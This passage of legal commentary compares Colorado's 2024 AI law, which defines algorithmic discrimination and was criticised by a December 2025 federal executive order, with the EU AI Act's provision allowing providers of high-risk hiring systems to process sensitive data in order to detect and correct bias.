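The original version of Colorado's AI law, passed in 2024, addressed corrections more explicitly. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, and exempted systems used only to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A federal executive order of December 2025 criticised the law on the ground that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups. That could happen if a company treated every difference as forbidden. But the definition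 covered only unlawful ones, and US law generally permits a difference in outcomes that an employer can justify by the needs of the job.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems, including hiring systems, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, a provider could not compare similar people from different groups, and so could not tell whether its correction had gone beyond equal treatment. This permission does not by itself allow the finished system to apply different standards to different groups.
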